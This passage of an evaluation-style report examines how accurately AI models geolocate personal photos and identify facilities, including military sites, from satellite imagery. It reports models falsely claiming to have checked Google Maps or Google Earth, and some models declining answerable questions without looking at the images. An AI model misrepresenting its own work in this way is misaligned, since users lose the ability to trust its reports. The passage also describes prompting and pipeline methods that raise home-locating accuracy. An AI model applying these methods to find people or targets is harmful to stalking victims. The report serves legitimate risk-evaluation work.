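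The pictures also differed, since Street View shows whatever is beside the road, while Flickr users upload pictures of things they found worth photographing. PIGEON's sister system had similar median errors on both kinds, 383 km on YFCC4k's Flickr pictures and 415 km on a set of Street View scenes, but it placed 10.4% of the Flickr pictures within 1 km and only 0.7% of the Street View scenes. This is a rough guide, because the system had trained on Flickr pictures and not on Street View. It suggests that comparing medians across the two kinds of picture, as Anthropic did, is fairly reasonable, but that comparing rates within 1 km would be very misleading.

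*GeoRC* (Talreja, Diao and colleagues, 2026) compared models with three GeoGuessr players of Champion Division standard on the same scenes. Radu Casapu, who won the 2025 GeoGuessr World Cup, and one other player each named the right country 97% of the time, and the third player did so 90% of the time. The best models were Gemini 2.5 Pro (91%), Gemini 3 Pro (90%) and GPT-5 (88%), while four smaller open-weight models scored between 58% and 69%. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. The researchers concluded that people were still slightly ahead, though the difference probably depends on how the test is set up.

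Part of the experts' skill was specific to the game. They sometimes used its compass, which the models did not have, and hundreds of the clues they cited involved the game or Street View itself, such as the camera car or camera quality. Phone photos lack these clues, so the experts might lose some of their lead on ordinary pictures. Naming the right country also requires far less precision than finding the right street.

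On this evidence, Anthropic's phrase is fair only for the narrow skill of quickly judging roughly where in the world a single picture was taken. Extending the phrase to investigators would be a mistake. Amnesty's team in the Tigray case used satellite images and a terrain model to locate the scene far more precisely than a GeoGuessr player is expected to. None of these studies compares 2026 models with experts who have such tools and the time to use them.

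### Photographs that nobody had published

Bellingcat's October 2026 test was closer to an investigator's work. Postma and Ramalho used 52 photographs that had never appeared on the internet, including some they expected to be hard, and asked each system for a single set of coordinates per photograph. They tested recent versions of Claude, Grok, Gemini, ChatGPT and Mistral; the open-weight model Kimi K2.6; the commercial service GeoSeer; and GeoCLIP, a specialised system from 2023.

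Anthropic's Opus and Fable and Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best. Several models placed at least 10 of the 52 photos within 1 km, and the leading ones placed more than half within 25 km. Ten of 52 is 19%, but with so few photos the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 32%. Mythos Preview's 23.7% is well within that range, which is some evidence that Anthropic's figure does not depend on its choice of pictures.

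Bellingcat ranked the models by two scores. One was GeoGuessr's 5,000-point score, which *X Marks the Spot* also reports. Haas and colleagues worked out the formula for this score by recording results from the game.

| Error | GeoGuessr score |
|---|---|
| 500 m | 4,998 |
| 5 km | 4,983 |
| 50 km | 4,835 |
| 500 km | 3,577 |
| 5,000 km | 175 |

GeoGuessr's score barely distinguishes between small errors, so Bellingcat added a "Mean Log Score", which runs from 0 to 100 and gives equal credit for every tenfold reduction in error. Cutting the error from 5 km to 500 m earns as much as cutting it from 500 km to 50 km. GeoGuessr's formula gives 15 points for the first improvement and 1,258 for the second.

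The choice of score affected the ranking in a smaller test that 澎湃新闻 published in November 2026. Its fact-checkers gave six models and tools ten photos from colleagues' phones, each taken in a different country. The free version of ChatGPT, running GPT-6, had a median error of 390 m and placed six of the ten within 1 km. But GeoSeer and the Chinese chatbot Doubao got higher total GeoGuessr scores because they were more consistent across different kinds of scene, though less precise on most pictures. The median error was 259 km for the free version of Gemini, running Gemini 3, and 420 km for a DeepSeek model from October 2026. The fact-checkers ran the test only once and warned that chance could have affected the results.

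Before the test, the fact-checkers rated how hard each picture would be for a person to locate. They rated a Los Angeles street scene with a clear bus stop sign and a landmark building as the easiest, but it was only the seventh easiest for the AI systems, mainly because Gemini placed it in Japan. Every system located a picture from Spain to within 1 km, although the fact-checkers had rated it moderately hard. If professionals can't predict which pictures a model can easily locate, people deciding what to post online probably can't either.

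Bellingcat still thinks people are needed to find the exact spot, but its staff see a marked improvement since their earlier tests. In August 2025, only Google AI Mode identified the beach at Noordwijk, which many other models mistook for Scheveningen, according to GIJN's reprint of the results. The 2026 photos were harder, so the scores from the two rounds don't measure how much the models improved.

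An investigator still has to work out which answers to trust, and the models' explanations are a poor guide. In one example from GeoRC, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the Cyrillic text of a blurry bus stop sign, named a nearby village and wrote that a Google Maps search had confirmed the location. The model correctly placed the scene in Ukraine, but its explanation was false because it had no access to Google Maps.

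Talreja and colleagues also scored how closely the models' explanations matched those of human experts. The experts' explanations averaged 57 out of 100 when compared with one another, while the best model scored 44. The smaller open-weight models did only slightly better than a language model that knew the answer and invented clues without seeing the picture. Weak explanations make the models less useful to a careful investigator, but they do little to protect a victim from someone willing to try several addresses.

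### Selfies and homes

Travel pictures and street scenes are not what worries most people about stalking. *Doxing via the Lens* introduced DoxBench, a set of 500 photographs that researchers took with iPhones in six parts of California. They posed for many of these themselves, to imitate what people put on social media. The set has three main levels of risk:

- low, for an identifiable person away from home;
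- medium, for a home or its immediate surroundings with no identifiable person;
- high, for an identifiable person at home.

The researchers asked 13 models, "Where is it?" The models ranged from a November 2024 version of GPT-4o to GPT-5, released in August 2025. For comparison, 268 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers without expertise in geolocation did the same task. The table's last column uses a radius of 564 metres because California's privacy law treats a location that precise as sensitive personal information.

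| | Share of photos answered | Median error when answered | Share of all photos within 564 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 4.6 km | 19.7% |
| GPT-5 | 78% | 4.4 km | 17.4% |
| o3 | 81% | 5.5 km | 14.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (open-weight) | 89% | 30.9 km | 7.5% |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 0.4 km | 6.0% |
| People without expertise | 99% | 37.2 km | 6.0% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro came within 564 metres of the correct location about three times as often as the people did. This is the most direct evidence that models can outperform the ordinary person who might want to find someone, and the models tested are now more than a year old.

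GPT-4o had the lowest median error in the table, 400 metres, but it answered only 13% of the questions. With a different prompt, it gave an address for about three-quarters of the photos it had left unanswered, and 11.6% of those photos then had an answer within 564 metres, so the first prompt had understated what it could do. GPT-4o would look like the best at this task if a developer published only the median error, but no better than an untrained person if the developer published only the last column.

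Accuracy fell as the risk level rose. The average share of photos that models placed within 564 metres was about 11 percentage points lower at medium risk than at low risk, and almost 3 points lower again at high risk, the group made up of pictures of people at home. The researchers also took some pictures that showed the surroundings only in a reflection, and the models placed fewer than 4% of these within 564 metres.

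DoxBench's median errors are much smaller than those in Anthropic's test, but its task was also much easier. All 500 photos are from California, so a model that recognises a Californian suburb and guesses a big city in the state can't be very far off. The researchers also deliberately included house numbers, licence plates and other identifying details. A typical selfie may contain fewer clues, so the true rate for ordinary users could be lower than the rate in the table.

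### What search tools and agents add

Unlike the models in Anthropic's photo test, many commercial products can search the web. In 澎湃新闻's test, ChatGPT identified a pier in a photograph of the Chilean coast, then found a government decree that mentioned a pier, a promenade and boathouses in a particular bay. Other models could check their guesses in a similar way when shop signs were readable.

Search is less useful for a bare hillside or an empty shore, which may have nothing distinctive to look up. It can also make a mistake worse. 澎湃新闻's fact-checkers warn that a model whose first guess is wrong may keep finding material that seems to support it.

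Agents combine a model with several tools and a sequence of checks. The fact-checkers tested one called Geo-Sleuth, which uses OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and compares a photo with maps, satellite images and street-level pictures. It placed six of the ten photos within 1 km, the same number as ChatGPT. Its median error was higher, at 630 m, but that difference means little with only ten photos. The fact-checkers think the agent may struggle with natural landscapes because it relies heavily on matching images. Its reports include an estimated margin of error and a confidence rating, which could help a user decide whether to trust an answer if the ratings are accurate.

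Simpler arrangements can also improve accuracy. *Doxing via the Lens* tested having one model list the clues in a picture and another use them to find the location. Among photos the models had already been willing to locate, this raised the share placed within 564 metres by an average of about 6 percentage points, compared with having one model do both jobs. The tests used models from 2024 and 2025, and newer models that reason at length before answering may gain less.

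It is hard to tell from a model's answer which tools it used. After 澎湃新闻's test, ChatGPT wrote that it had not really matched the terrain in Google Earth, and GeoRC found that models without any tools cited Google Maps, Street View and Google Earth. To measure how much tools help, a developer would need to run the same photos with and without them and keep its own record of every search. Until someone does that on a large scale, Anthropic's results are probably best treated as a lower estimate of what a user with tools could achieve.

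### Has the model seen the picture before?

A model may have seen some of Flickr's public photographs during training, along with captions that named the place, just as it may have seen the old tweets in Anthropic's text test. Anthropic checked this with photographs from after its models' training data ended and got a similar pattern of results. Bellingcat and 澎湃新闻 avoided the problem by using unpublished pictures. Di Gisi, Fenza and colleagues tested nine models, including five versions of Gemini, on images that appear in no public dataset (*Benchmarking Multimodal LLMs on Closed-World Image Geolocation*). Anthropic's check and Bellingcat's results make it unlikely that memorised pictures explain most of recent models' accuracy.

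A system may also recognise the photographer instead of the place. Pictures from one account often share a camera, a style and a few locations. If some of these pictures are in the system's training data or database and others are in the test, the system can match them and get the location right without having learned much about the place.

Jiang and colleagues found that in four of the five benchmarks they examined, between 56% and 98% of the test pictures came from photographers whose work also appeared in the data that specialised systems use. The collection usually paired with YFCC4k also contained 534 of that benchmark's test pictures, almost 12% of them.

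To measure the effect, the researchers removed every picture by a YFCC4k test photographer from the database that three of the systems search. They made a control database of the same size by removing the test pictures and then others at random. GeoRanker, the top-ranked specialised system, placed 25.1% of the test photos within 1 km using the control database, but only 12.1% without the photographers' other pictures. On a separate benchmark of street-level images, removing shared photographers lowered three systems' accuracy at identifying the country by 27 to 39 percentage points compared with a control.

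General-purpose models don't search these databases, so their scores stayed the same while those of specialised systems fell. On YFCC4k, Gemini-3.8-Flash rose from third place to first and GPT-6.1-Sol from fifth to second. This matters for safety decisions because the usual rankings made specialised systems look like the bigger threat. General-purpose chatbots now appear more accurate at locating a stranger's photo when that person's other pictures aren't in any database. The older YFCC4k scores are also probably too high, so progress since PlaNet has likely been greater than it appears.

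Jiang and colleagues treat the general-purpose models as free of this problem, which may be too generous. Those models learn from enormous amounts of web material, which could include other pictures by the same Flickr users, and outsiders usually can't check whether it does. Anthropic's test on newer photos wouldn't fully rule out the problem if the photographers had posted older pictures from the same places. A private collection from people who have never posted photographs publicly would be a better test.

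### Famous places, rich regions and private lives

People often photograph the same places. Haas and colleagues found that in four common benchmarks, 58% to 77% of the test pictures were taken within 100 metres of a location in their training data. A model's ability to recognise a famous square is weak evidence that it could find an ordinary bungalow.

A single average can hide this difference. Suppose half the pictures in a test show well-known places and half show obscure ones, and a model places 45% of the first group within 1 km but only 2.4% of the second. Its overall rate would be 23.7%, the same as Mythos Preview's. Mythos Preview's actual split may be very different, but we can't tell from the overall rate. Developers could publish separate results for landmarks, ordinary streets, homes and indoor scenes.

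Accuracy also depends on where the photo was taken. PIGEON had a median error of less than 10 km for the most densely populated fifth of its test locations, compared with 44 km overall. Cities have more signs, distinctive buildings and other clues, and more people photograph them. *From Pixels to Places* (2025) argues that earlier tests did not look closely enough at geographical bias, and assembles three datasets covering different regions and both urban and rural scenes. Anthropic balanced its photos across continents, which keeps Europe and North America from dominating the results, but a good average for South America could still come mostly from Rio de Janeiro and Buenos Aires.

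Many studies use Street View because it covers much of the world and comes with exact coordinates, but it is a poor substitute for the pictures people post of themselves. Grainge and colleagues tested 25 models on four datasets in 2025 and found that the models did badly on generic street scenes but much better on images that resembled social media posts. A developer that tested only on Street View could therefore underestimate the risk to people who share holiday pictures. Testing only on holiday pictures could overestimate the risk from pictures of homes, since the models tested on DoxBench did worse on those than on pictures of people in public places. Neither kind of picture is a good guide to what a model can infer from a selfie in someone's kitchen. Researchers can't ethically collect strangers' selfies and check them against their home addresses, so DoxBench's creators posed for the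 pictures themselves.

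## How well models identify facilities from satellite images and maps

Researchers have tested models far less on facilities than on photographs, and most of their tests are easier than the tasks that worry people. In a typical test, a model is given a satellite image of an industrial site and picks its type from a short list. The best general-purpose models now do this well. They are noticeably worse at judging a military site's role, and there seems to be no public test of whether they can tell that a site's real purpose differs from its apparent one.

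### From objects to function

Working out what a site is for starts with the objects in the image, such as chimneys, storage tanks and railway sidings. Few of these identify a site on their own, since many kinds of plant have a chimney. Their arrangement is more informative. A heap of coal next to a boiler house and cooling towers suggests a power station, while one next to blast furnaces suggests a steelworks. Maps can show features that are hard to see from above, such as the route of a buried pipeline, and written records may name the owner. The last step is to judge which function best fits all the evidence.

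*Aperture* indicates how much the arrangement matters. The researchers asked a model yes-or-no questions about the parts each type of facility should have, then picked the type whose parts got the strongest answers. They report macro-F1, the F1 score averaged over facility types so that each type counts equally. Gemma 4, an open-weight model from Google, scored 55% when it judged the parts only from close-up crops and 79% when it judged them from the whole image. Combining the two views raised the score only to 80%.

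Human analysts start work before they look at an image. *A Guide to Satellite Imagery Analysis for the Nuclear Age* (Krawec, 2025), written for new analysts and published by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), whose researchers track nuclear weapons, lists four steps: establishing the context, collecting images, analysing them and drawing conclusions. *Eyes in the Sky* (Korda, 2026) recounts that open-source researchers discovered 320 new missile silos in China in 2021, and that Korda's FAS team had followed the country's nuclear programme for years through traces in its state media.

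AI agents can do some of this gathering too. *Google Earth AI Geospatial Reasoning Agent* (2026) includes a test in which the agent must choose the right collection of images from a catalogue of more than 400 before doing the analysis.

The final judgement is harder for some sites than others. A model may recognise a well-known nuclear power station from captioned pictures in its training data, but it has to classify a new one by its reactor buildings and cooling towers. If someone has put a weapons workshop inside an ordinary warehouse, neither memory nor the shape of the roof will help much, so the model would have to infer the concealed use from other evidence.

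### Industrial sites

Most public evidence is about classifying facilities by broad type. *Aperture* tested four general-purpose models on its dataset of 800 sites, each of which was a coal power station, a nuclear power station, an oil refinery, a liquefied gas terminal, a steelworks or a sewage works. It also used some facilities from Functional Map of the World, a 2018 dataset that labels buildings and land by use. The table shows macro-F1 when a model had only the names of the types to choose from, and when it also checked for parts.

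| | 800 industrial sites, names only | With parts checked | Functional Map of the World facilities, names only | With parts checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.1% | 95.7% | 78.7% | 81.2% |
| Gemma 4 (open-weight) | 70.4% | 80.2% | 73.2% | 76.6% |
| GLM-4.6V (open-weight) | 50.1% | 66.6% | 68.2% | 71.5% |
| Qwen3.5 (open-weight) | 48.3% | 66.6% | 66.8% | 72.2% |

Random guessing among six types would score roughly 17%. Gemini was accurate when given only the names. Checking for parts helped the two weakest models most, raising their scores on the industrial sites by 16 and 18 points. A developer that tested an open-weight model with one plain question would therefore underestimate what a user with a better method could get from it.

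These scores don't show how well the models would do in a real search. Every picture in the main test showed one of the six types, whereas most places on a map are none of them. The locations also came from public government records, so a model could have recognised some of the sites from memory. One way to check would be to use only plants built after the model's training data ended.

To see what the method relied on, the researchers digitally erased three characteristic parts from each of 90 images. On average, the score for the correct type fell by at least a third of a point on a scale from 0 to 1. For steelworks, though, the score from a plain question about the type didn't fall at all, so the model must have used something else in the picture. Hiding a few obvious features might not be enough to disguise a site.

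A user would also struggle to know which answers to trust. Gemma gave a confidence of at least 90% in 98.7% of its 35,200 answers about whether a part was visible. Its average confidence was almost the same whether it reported a part as present or absent.

Image quality greatly affects how well models identify facilities. *Infra-Bench CLS* (Guthrie, Oughton and colleagues, 2026) tested specialised systems, not chatbots, on 18,756 infrastructure sites worldwide, using free satellite images in which each pixel covers 10 metres by 10 metres, about the size of a house. The best system reached a macro-F1 of 57.9% over ten types of site, compared with 39.2% for a simple network trained only on the benchmark's own examples. It did well on airports (85.3%), railway stations (82.1%) and data centres (77.6%), but scored only between 27.5% and 46.2% on many types of power facility.

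The poor results for power facilities are relevant to the threat because an attacker might have most to learn about the unremarkable buildings that an electricity network depends on. Sharper images may improve these results, and Guthrie and colleagues recommend testing this. Some of the apparent errors may also come from the benchmark's labels, which are taken from OpenStreetMap. When the researchers checked 376 power facilities in Maine and New Hampshire by hand, they found that mappers had often confused two kinds of substation and had left some out. A system could therefore have been marked wrong for identifying one of these substations correctly.

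### Military sites

*RRS-10K* (Lai, Qi and colleagues, 2026) is the public test closest to the worry about targeting. It contains 10,738 military satellite images from 24 countries, and several of its creators work at China's National University of Defense Technology. *RRS-10K* tested 43 multimodal models, mostly with multiple-choice questions. Some questions asked for the broad type of site (launch site, training ground, radar facility, port, barracks or airport) or for a narrower subtype, such as a kind of radar. Others asked for the site's main operational role, such as logistics, reconnaissance or training, and whether it was civilian, military or dual-use.

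| | Broad type | Subtype | Operational role | Civilian, military or dual-use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.7% | 87.9% | 66.7% | 87.4% |
| GPT-4o | 80.8% | 77.2% | 63.8% | 73.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B (open-weight) | 70.5% | 64.5% | 48.5% | 75.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58.0% | 69.5% | 40.9% | 49.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 61.0% | 41.2% | 39.7% | 30.3% |
| Phi-3-Vision (small, open-weight) | 33.1% | 55.0% | 26.7% | 96.8% |
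| *Average of 43 models* | 50.0% | 54.0% | 28.7% | 61.1% |

The operational role column matters most here because it measures whether models can tell what a site is for, not only what it looks like. The average model barely beat the 25% expected from guessing at random among four options. Gemini 3 Flash got two-thirds right, far better than chance but 21 points below its score for subtypes. Facilities with similar layouts can have different purposes, and the models were evidently much better at identifying layouts than purposes.

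I doubt that the last column tests the same thing. Phi-3-Vision, a small model that scored close to chance on operational role, beat every other model at deciding whether a site was civilian, military or dual-use. All the images are military-related, so a model that tends to answer "military" whatever it sees would probably do very well.

GPT-5.4 did much worse than the older GPT-4o on all four tasks, even though Lai and colleagues had used GPT-5.4 to draft the answers that human reviewers then corrected. Refusals might explain part of the gap if the scoring counts them as wrong answers.

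An analyst's job is harder than this test in at least one respect, because an analyst isn't given four options to choose from. Lai and colleagues also removed the wrong options that most resembled the image, along with those that were too easy, so the models didn't have to rule out the closest lookalikes. But the models tested are all older than the best ones now available, so the results may understate what current models can do.

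The biggest gap in this evidence is the lack of a human comparison. Lai and colleagues compare models only with one another, and there seems to be no published test that compares general-purpose models with trained imagery analysts at identifying facilities. So we can't tell from these scores whether 67% on operational role is poor or about what an analyst would score from a single image.

### Where the models struggle

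Satellite images are much larger than most pictures people give to chatbots, and the objects in them are much smaller. *Aperture* notes that when an image covering four square kilometres shrinks to the size its models receive, a gas storage sphere may occupy only two or three pixels. *A Benchmark for Ultra-High-Resolution Remote Sensing MLLMs* (2025) used images of up to about 300 million pixels and reported "uniformly low performance" across open and closed models.

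Specialised training may help models interpret satellite images. *Multimodal Large Language Models for Remote Sensing Image Understanding* (2026) compared general-purpose models with models adapted to satellite images. Recent general-purpose models often did well on two benchmarks, but the adapted models did best on a third, which uses very large images. Some of the models were released after the third benchmark was made public, so the comparison may not be entirely fair.

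Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern across 28 tasks in *OmniEarth*, a benchmark they designed partly to improve on GEOBench-VLM, an earlier test of how well models interpret satellite images. The 19 models they tested did well on some tasks about the image as a whole, but struggled to mark exactly where something was or to apply specialist knowledge.

Some models also received the questions without the pictures. On certain tasks they did about as well as they had with the pictures, which means they had been answering from the wording of the question. A developer that tests facility identification should include the same control, because a phrase like "heavily guarded compound" in the question reveals much of the answer.

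Locating objects precisely was the weakest skill in *RRS-10K* too. When Lai and colleagues asked models to draw a box around a described object, GPT-5.4 succeeded about half the time, and most open-weight models scored close to zero. But Gemini 3 Flash, the best model overall, scored exactly zero. It could probably find at least some of the objects, so it may have given coordinates in a format that the scoring didn't accept.

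Models' general vision has improved since many of these tests. In June 2026, Understanding AI's *Anthropic has caught up to OpenAI in image understanding* reported that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 could consistently solve many visual problems that the best models of 2025 had failed to solve. It judged their geometric reasoning to be about as good as a young child's, which is a serious weakness because identifying facilities depends on seeing how the parts of a site fit together. Both models now have successors.

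The best recent evidence is *EarthRecord* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, November 2026). It tests models on changes in the land, such as forest loss and the spread of buildings, so it bears only indirectly on identifying facilities. But it uses newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which work as agents with raw satellite data, programming tools and an image viewer. Each agent attempted every question three times, and a question counted as correct only if all three answers were right.

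The six leading models succeeded on 92.0% of the questions they could answer by calculating from measurements already in the data, but on only 61.1% of those that required them to map something from the images. Identifying facilities is more like the second group, because satellite data contains no measurement that directly identifies a site as a refinery, for example.

Part of that weakness came from models not trying to answer. On one set of questions that needed a map, three OpenAI models answered "insufficient evidence" in 46% to 67% of attempts, usually without opening an image. When they did give an answer, they were right 85% to 98% of the time. The questions they answered may have been easier, but Opus 5.5 correctly answered nearly half of the ones that GPT-6 Astra always declined. A developer measuring a dangerous capability would need to keep a model from giving up this early.

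### Concealed use

Analysts may have to infer a lot about underground sites. One example is Pickaxe Mountain, a fortified complex in Iran that analysts have watched publicly for some time. Observatorio Global UDLAP's *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* summarises a study of the site by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank. The images show construction, but the site's purpose of protecting nuclear-related work is an assessment. The analysts also inferred that the site wasn't yet handling nuclear material, partly because they saw no signs of it such as high-security transport vehicles.

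Reasoning like this requires knowing what should have been visible and why its absence might be misleading. Existing benchmarks don't test that because they use sites whose purpose is already known.

Institutes that work on nuclear safeguards have studied related problems. In *Deep learning applications on satellite imagery datasets*, Lee and Song (2025) trained a specialised network to pick out structures in images of well-known nuclear complexes. This helps with verification, but the network does not determine what a facility is for. Argonne National Laboratory's *Optimizing Geospatial Assessments for Nuclear Safeguards Applications with Large Language Models* tested whether language models could locate places named in text. In *FatCat*, Puyleart, Grimes and colleagues (2026) used multimodal models to review surveillance images.

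Anthropic's targeting post names facilities as possible targets but doesn't test whether models can identify them. Anthropic leaves pinpointing a location in near-real time on a thinly populated battlefield to future research. The misuse it has reported also provides little evidence of how well models identify facilities, because the naval reconnaissance effort involved gathering satellite images, not necessarily interpreting them.

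There is very little public evidence on whether models can identify a facility's concealed use, which is the most worrying version of this skill. Weak results at judging operational role suggest that current models would find this difficult, but that is a guess based on an easier task and on tests in which the model saw a single image. An agent that could compare the image with maps and written records might notice that a building's connections didn't match its supposed purpose, and nobody has published a test of how often it would.

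The owner of a sensitive site can also try to mislead the model. *An Expanding Counter-AI Matrix* (2025) considers ways to do this in arms control, including tampering with training data and fooling a trained model. *EarthRecord* gives a rough idea of how easily current agents can be misled. For 22 questions, Zhang and colleagues altered the readings from one satellite, although nothing on the ground had changed, and 53.5% of the answers that had been right became wrong. The agents could have detected every alteration by comparing the data with another satellite's, but often they didn't. An agent that doesn't cross-check its images would probably be vulnerable to camouflage as well, though this experiment didn't test that.

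### When most flags are wrong

Even an accurate model will produce mostly false alarms when the sites it screens for are rare. Suppose a model screens 10,000 sites, of which 20 are sensitive. It flags 90% of the sensitive sites (its sensitivity) and correctly passes over 95% of the ordinary ones (its specificity). It will then flag 18 sensitive sites and 499 of the 9,980 ordinary ones, so only about 3.5% of its 517 flags will be right.

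The same result follows from the odds. Before the search, the odds that a site was sensitive were 20 to 9,980, or 1 to 499. A sensitive site is 18 times as likely to get a flag as an ordinary one (90% divided by 5%), so a flag raises the odds to 18 to 499. This is a large increase, but the odds are still low because they started very low.

Such a model would be much more useful to an intelligence agency than to a small group with no analysts and no other information. The agency could give its analysts 517 sites to check instead of 10,000 and miss only two of the sensitive ones. Specialised detectors have worked this way for years. In 2017, researchers at the University of Missouri used a neural network to search a large area of south-eastern China for surface-to-air missile sites, and people then checked the candidates. If the small group acted on one of the model's flags, it would have the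 wrong site about 28 times out of 29.

Specificity matters more than sensitivity here. Raising sensitivity from 90% to 100% would add two correct flags, making 3.9% of flags correct. Raising specificity from 95% to 99.9% would cut false alarms from 499 to about 10, making 64% of flags correct.

Existing benchmarks are badly suited to measuring specificity this high. *RRS-10K* consists of military-related images, so it doesn't measure how often a model would mistake an ordinary warehouse for a depot. *SAMChat* (2025), which adapted a small model to recognise missile sites from 318 images of 129 sites, added 100 civilian images to check for false alarms. But a model that made no mistakes on those 100 images could plausibly still have a false-alarm rate of up to 3%, which would mean about 300 false alarms in the example above. A developer would need to test a model on thousands of ordinary sites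 to distinguish 99% specificity from 99.9%.

A second source can greatly change the result if its mistakes differ from the model's. Suppose someone checks each flagged site against written records, and this check also has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. The table compares a check whose errors are independent of the model's with one that wrongly confirms half of the model's false alarms.

| | Sensitive sites remaining | Ordinary sites remaining | Share that are sensitive |
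|---|---|---|---|
| Before the search | 20 | 9,980 | 0.2% |
| After the model's flags | 18 | 499 | 3.5% |
| After an independent check | 16 | 25 | 39% |
| After a check that repeats half the false alarms | 16 | 250 | 6% |

A second model's reading of the same image is unlikely to be an independent check, because a roof that misled the first model may well mislead the second. A map label may not be independent either if a volunteer based it on that image. A company's financial records or a witness on the ground would be better, since whatever made an ordinary building look suspicious from above probably wouldn't affect them.

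Two sources can also agree because both are out of date. *Google Earth AI Geospatial Reasoning Agent* used a modified version of one benchmark partly because the data behind the questions had changed since the benchmark was built. Before the strike on the school in Minab, both the satellite images and the military's record were reportedly out of date. Checking a record against an image can't reveal the mistake if both are from before the site changed.

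## What a model adds to tools and data already available

Accuracy scores don't show how much a model helps anyone. When a model finds a street in ten seconds, it may save someone only the ten minutes they would have spent with a free search tool, or it may give them a location they would never have found. To measure marginal uplift, researchers have to keep the person, the goal and the time allowed the same and change only whether the model is available.

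The uplift a model gives a person can be larger or smaller than the gap between their separate scores. In *Doxing via the Lens*, untrained people placed 6.0% of photos within 564 metres, and Gemini 2.5 Pro placed 19.7%. Suppose an untrained person has both their own guess and Gemini's, and always knows which is better. If Gemini places every photo they would have placed anyway, their score rises to 19.7%, an uplift of 13.7 points. If the two never succeed on the same photo, it rises to 25.7%, an uplift of 19.7 points. If the person can't tell which guess is better, they may gain much less. *Doxing via the Lens* tested people and models separately, so its results don't show which case is closest to the truth.

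How much a model adds also depends on which year's tools it is compared with. OpenAI's test of whether a harm is "net new" suggests the tools of 2021 as the baseline. Any good current model probably adds a lot to those, but it adds much less to today's tools, which include rival chatbots. If five companies released equally good models in the same month, each could truthfully report almost no uplift over the other four, even though together they had changed what a stalker can do. Developers would do better to report both comparisons, because the older baseline shows how much AI as a whole has added and the current one shows how much harm a developer could prevent by holding back one model.

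### Who is using it, and what do they lack?

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an introduction to dangerous-capability evaluations from the American think tank CSIS, treats a harm as something an attacker needs enough resources to cause. Every attacker starts with some, such as money, skills, weapons or staff. A model can add more, but the same addition may be enough for one attacker and leave another far short. CSIS therefore wants evaluators to specify the harm, the attacker and the attacker's existing resources before they measure which obstacle the model weakens. They should also record what obstacles remain and whether the model helps defenders.

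Suppose a man is looking for his former girlfriend. He has her photos, a car and plenty of time. If he already knows which city she moved to, a model that can only identify the right region adds nothing. He can't recognise an ordinary street, so the relevant uplift is how many more of her photos the model would help him locate to within walking distance of where they were taken. The model might also help her, because she could ask it what a photo reveals before she posts it.

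A stalker who has an address faces few further obstacles, since he only has to travel there. In biology, a novice with a good protocol still has difficult laboratory work to do. CSIS contrasts two studies. In one, non-experts with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In the other, a laboratory trial with 153 participants, AI made no significant difference to whether people completed the work. A test of whether people can find addresses may therefore track the harm more closely than a test of whether they can write protocols.

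A model might suggest a target that a small armed group hadn't considered, but the group would still need weapons and a way to get them there. When sensitive sites are rare, most of the sites a model flags as sensitive are not, and the group has few chances to recover from a wrong answer. A fair evaluation would compare the model's help with what the group's members could learn from public maps, local knowledge and driving past the site.

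A state would mainly save analysts' time by using a model, so the success rate may be the wrong measure. Evaluators would instead need to measure the hours of work per correct answer and check that quality hasn't fallen.

### Free search tools and specialised systems

For an ordinary person, the obvious alternative to an AI model is reverse image search, which looks for copies of a picture or similar ones. It works well on landmarks and less well on a new photo of a nondescript street. Even so, AI models found it hard to beat until recently. In June 2025, Bellingcat ran 500 tests using 25 of its staff's holiday photos. Google Lens, a free image search tool, did better than most of the AI models, and only the best models clearly did better than it.

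Two months later, Google AI Mode did best. It is a search product with a model built in, which makes the comparison harder to run because someone told to use only Google may now get a model's answer without asking for one.

Other systems are built specifically for geolocation. GeoCLIP, which anyone can download, matches a photo's features to likely coordinates, and GeoSeer offers geolocation commercially. Several tools can therefore already do part of the work of locating an ordinary outdoor picture without a new chatbot.

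### Raven and GeoSpy

Cox (2026), in *AI Company Lets Cops Pinpoint Specific Houses*, reported that Graylark Technologies' Raven, formerly GeoSpy, can match a photo of a room to a particular home. It draws on pictures of homes for rent or sale from sites such as Airbnb and Zillow. TechSpot's *Police are using AI to locate homes from a single interior photo* (2026) describes a demonstration in which Graylark's chief executive searched a region using a picture of a washing machine and dryer. Raven picks out distinctive details and finds the same property in different photographs, rather than simply looking for a copy of the picture.

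Which homes it can identify appears to depend on which have pictures online. TechSpot reports that it can't identify every home from an interior photo. *Image-Based Geolocation Using Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) listed GeoSpy in a review of geolocation tools, but there seems to be no independent published test of Raven's newer ability to match interiors. The public evidence for that ability is mostly the company's demonstrations, which presumably show successes.

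The known customers are police forces. In October 2024 an official in the Los Angeles Police Department's robbery and homicide division asked Graylark for a single licence, according to emails in 404 Media's *LAPD Eyes ‘GeoSpy’, an AI Tool That Can Geolocate Photos in Seconds*. The article also reports that GeoSpy could find the exact address for some indoor photos with no windows, and that its founder had shared a video about using it in relation to undocumented immigrants in Los Angeles. 404 Media's *Cops Are Buying ‘GeoSpy’, an AI That Geolocates Photos in Seconds* later confirmed that the Los Angeles force and the Miami-Dade Sheriff's Office had bought it. According to an internal Miami-Dade email, early testing "shows promise for developing investigative leads", which is encouraging but doesn't include an error rate. Graylark's chief executive also describes the result as a lead for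 investigators to verify.

The public could once use GeoSpy too. 404 Media's *The Powerful AI Tool That Cops (or Stalkers) Can Use* reported that people had used it for months and that some had asked for help stalking particular women. The founder pushed back strongly against these requests, and the company closed public access after 404 Media contacted him. The company now sells only to businesses and governments.

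This history affects how to measure uplift, because an attacker may not have access to every tool that exists. While GeoSpy was open to everyone, a chatbot with the same skill would have added little for a stalker. Once GeoSpy closed to the public, the same chatbot would have restored his ability to locate photos. It might still add nothing for a detective with a Raven licence. Restricting a tool to police doesn't guarantee that it won't be used for stalking. TechSpot notes that dozens of officers are accused of using licence-plate readers to stalk women.

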